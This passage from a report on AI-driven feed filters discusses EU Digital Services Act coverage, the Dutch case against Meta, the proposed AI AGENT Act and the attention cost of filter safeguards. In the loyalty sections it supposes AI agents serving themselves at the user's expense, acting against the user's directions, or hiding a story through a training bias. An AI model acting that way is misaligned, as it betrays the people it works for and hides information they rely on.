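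Some people want unfiltered material for its own sake. One of Pilot's participants wanted about 10% of the feed to ignore their preferences, and another wanted uncurated posts mixed in to keep finding new things. But unfiltered material can include whatever the filter was meant to stop. Someone who screens calls to avoid scams can't safely answer one in ten at random, but they could get unfiltered contact more safely by agreeing to visit a neighbour every week.

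### Does European law cover a filter the user chose?

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates recommender systems, the software platforms use to select and order what people see. Article 27 requires platforms to explain how these systems work and to make any choice between them easy to find. Under Article 38, very large platforms must also offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling, according to the European Parliament's summary.

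The Act defines a recommender system as one "used by an online platform" to suggest or prioritise information "in its online interface", as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions*. On a plain reading, this covers a filter that Meta builds into Facebook but not an independent browser extension that a user installs, because the platform doesn't use the extension.

The Act can still help someone with an independent filter by giving them a better feed to start from. A platform that doesn't profile its users can't adapt their feeds to a filter's mistakes, so wrongly hidden posts would keep arriving and appearing in the log.

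Getting platforms to comply has been slow. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes a case that the Dutch group Bits of Freedom brought against Meta. Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, but they switched people back to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved to another section. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the choice easy to find and to remember it. Meta changed its apps for Dutch users in January 2026, although about 4% of them still had the old version in mid-March. An appeal court upheld the order in March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court.

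According to datalawgy's *DSA tracker #8*, Ireland's media regulator has opened two investigations into similar complaints against Meta. The European Commission hasn't given detailed guidance on what makes a control compliant. Fabbri also asks whether people will use better controls once they have them, and Compass's results suggest that many won't without reminders.

### Would a duty of loyalty cover it?

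Lawyers owe their clients a duty of loyalty, so they can't profit at the client's expense. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) argues for imposing a similar duty on consumer AI agents, particularly in areas such as finance and health, and notes that companies don't currently have to disclose their agents' conflicts of interest. Loyal Agents' *Observable Contractual Loyalty* (2026) surveyed the terms of consumer AI products and found none that expressly accepted a duty of loyalty.

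The most developed proposal in the United States is the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that it is before the Senate Commerce Committee. The June draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), would let people authorise an AI agent to deal with any online platform that has more than 50 million US customers. The agent couldn't benefit itself in ways that harm the user, act against the user's directions, or use their data for advertising. It would have to keep records of its actions and show them to the user on request, and users couldn't waive any of these protections.

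*AI AGENT Act* (2026), a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, lists social media among the bill's intended uses and says that people should be free to change agents. So the bill could cover a filter that someone chose for X, if it connected through the official interface that platforms would have to maintain. But Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't address agents that work through the user's own browser, as Bouncer does. The draft also defines people who run an agent for themselves as providers, so they would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission before using the interface. The bill probably wouldn't cover a filter for email from a small company or for a local newspaper's website.

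The records might not cover everything a user needs, because the draft doesn't specify whether leaving a post out of a summary counts as an action. The bill would still support outside testing by recognising certification bodies that no single provider owns or mostly funds. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* notes that the privacy and security arrangements the plan depends on don't exist yet.

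It may also be unclear who owes the loyalty. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that trainers, hosts, developers and tool providers all influence how an agent behaves, whereas the law is designed for one agent acting for one person. For example, Google trained the model behind Bouncer, while Imbue wrote the extension and runs the default service. If a bias from Google's training caused Bouncer to hide a story, Imbue might still have been entirely loyal to the user.

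### What the safeguards cost in attention

Suppose someone spends an hour a day on 360 posts, at ten seconds each. A filter that hides half of them saves 30 minutes. The table shows, with invented but plausible figures, how much of that time four safeguards might use up.

| Safeguard | Minutes a day |
|---|---|
| Glancing at a one-second line for each of 180 hidden posts | 3 |
| Checking five random hidden posts | 0.8 |
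| Judging 18 posts on which two filters disagree | 3 |
| Reading one newspaper outside the filter | 15 |

Together they take about 22 of the 30 minutes. Local models and outside tests require less of the user's attention because machines or other people do most of the work, but somebody still has to read the results and decide whether to switch filters.

People may resent even small demands. Half of Pilot's participants felt that curating a feed defeated the purpose of opening one, and the share who agreed that the controls interfered with reading rose from one in ten with the simplest set to five in ten with the fullest. Four said how much effort they would make depended on what was at stake, and one of them would put a lot into a feed of research papers but little into one about travel or food. A filter could likewise ask for checks on posts about medicine and elections but not cryptocurrency.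 That would work only if it sorted posts by subject correctly, so some of the checks would have to cover posts it had classed as unimportant.
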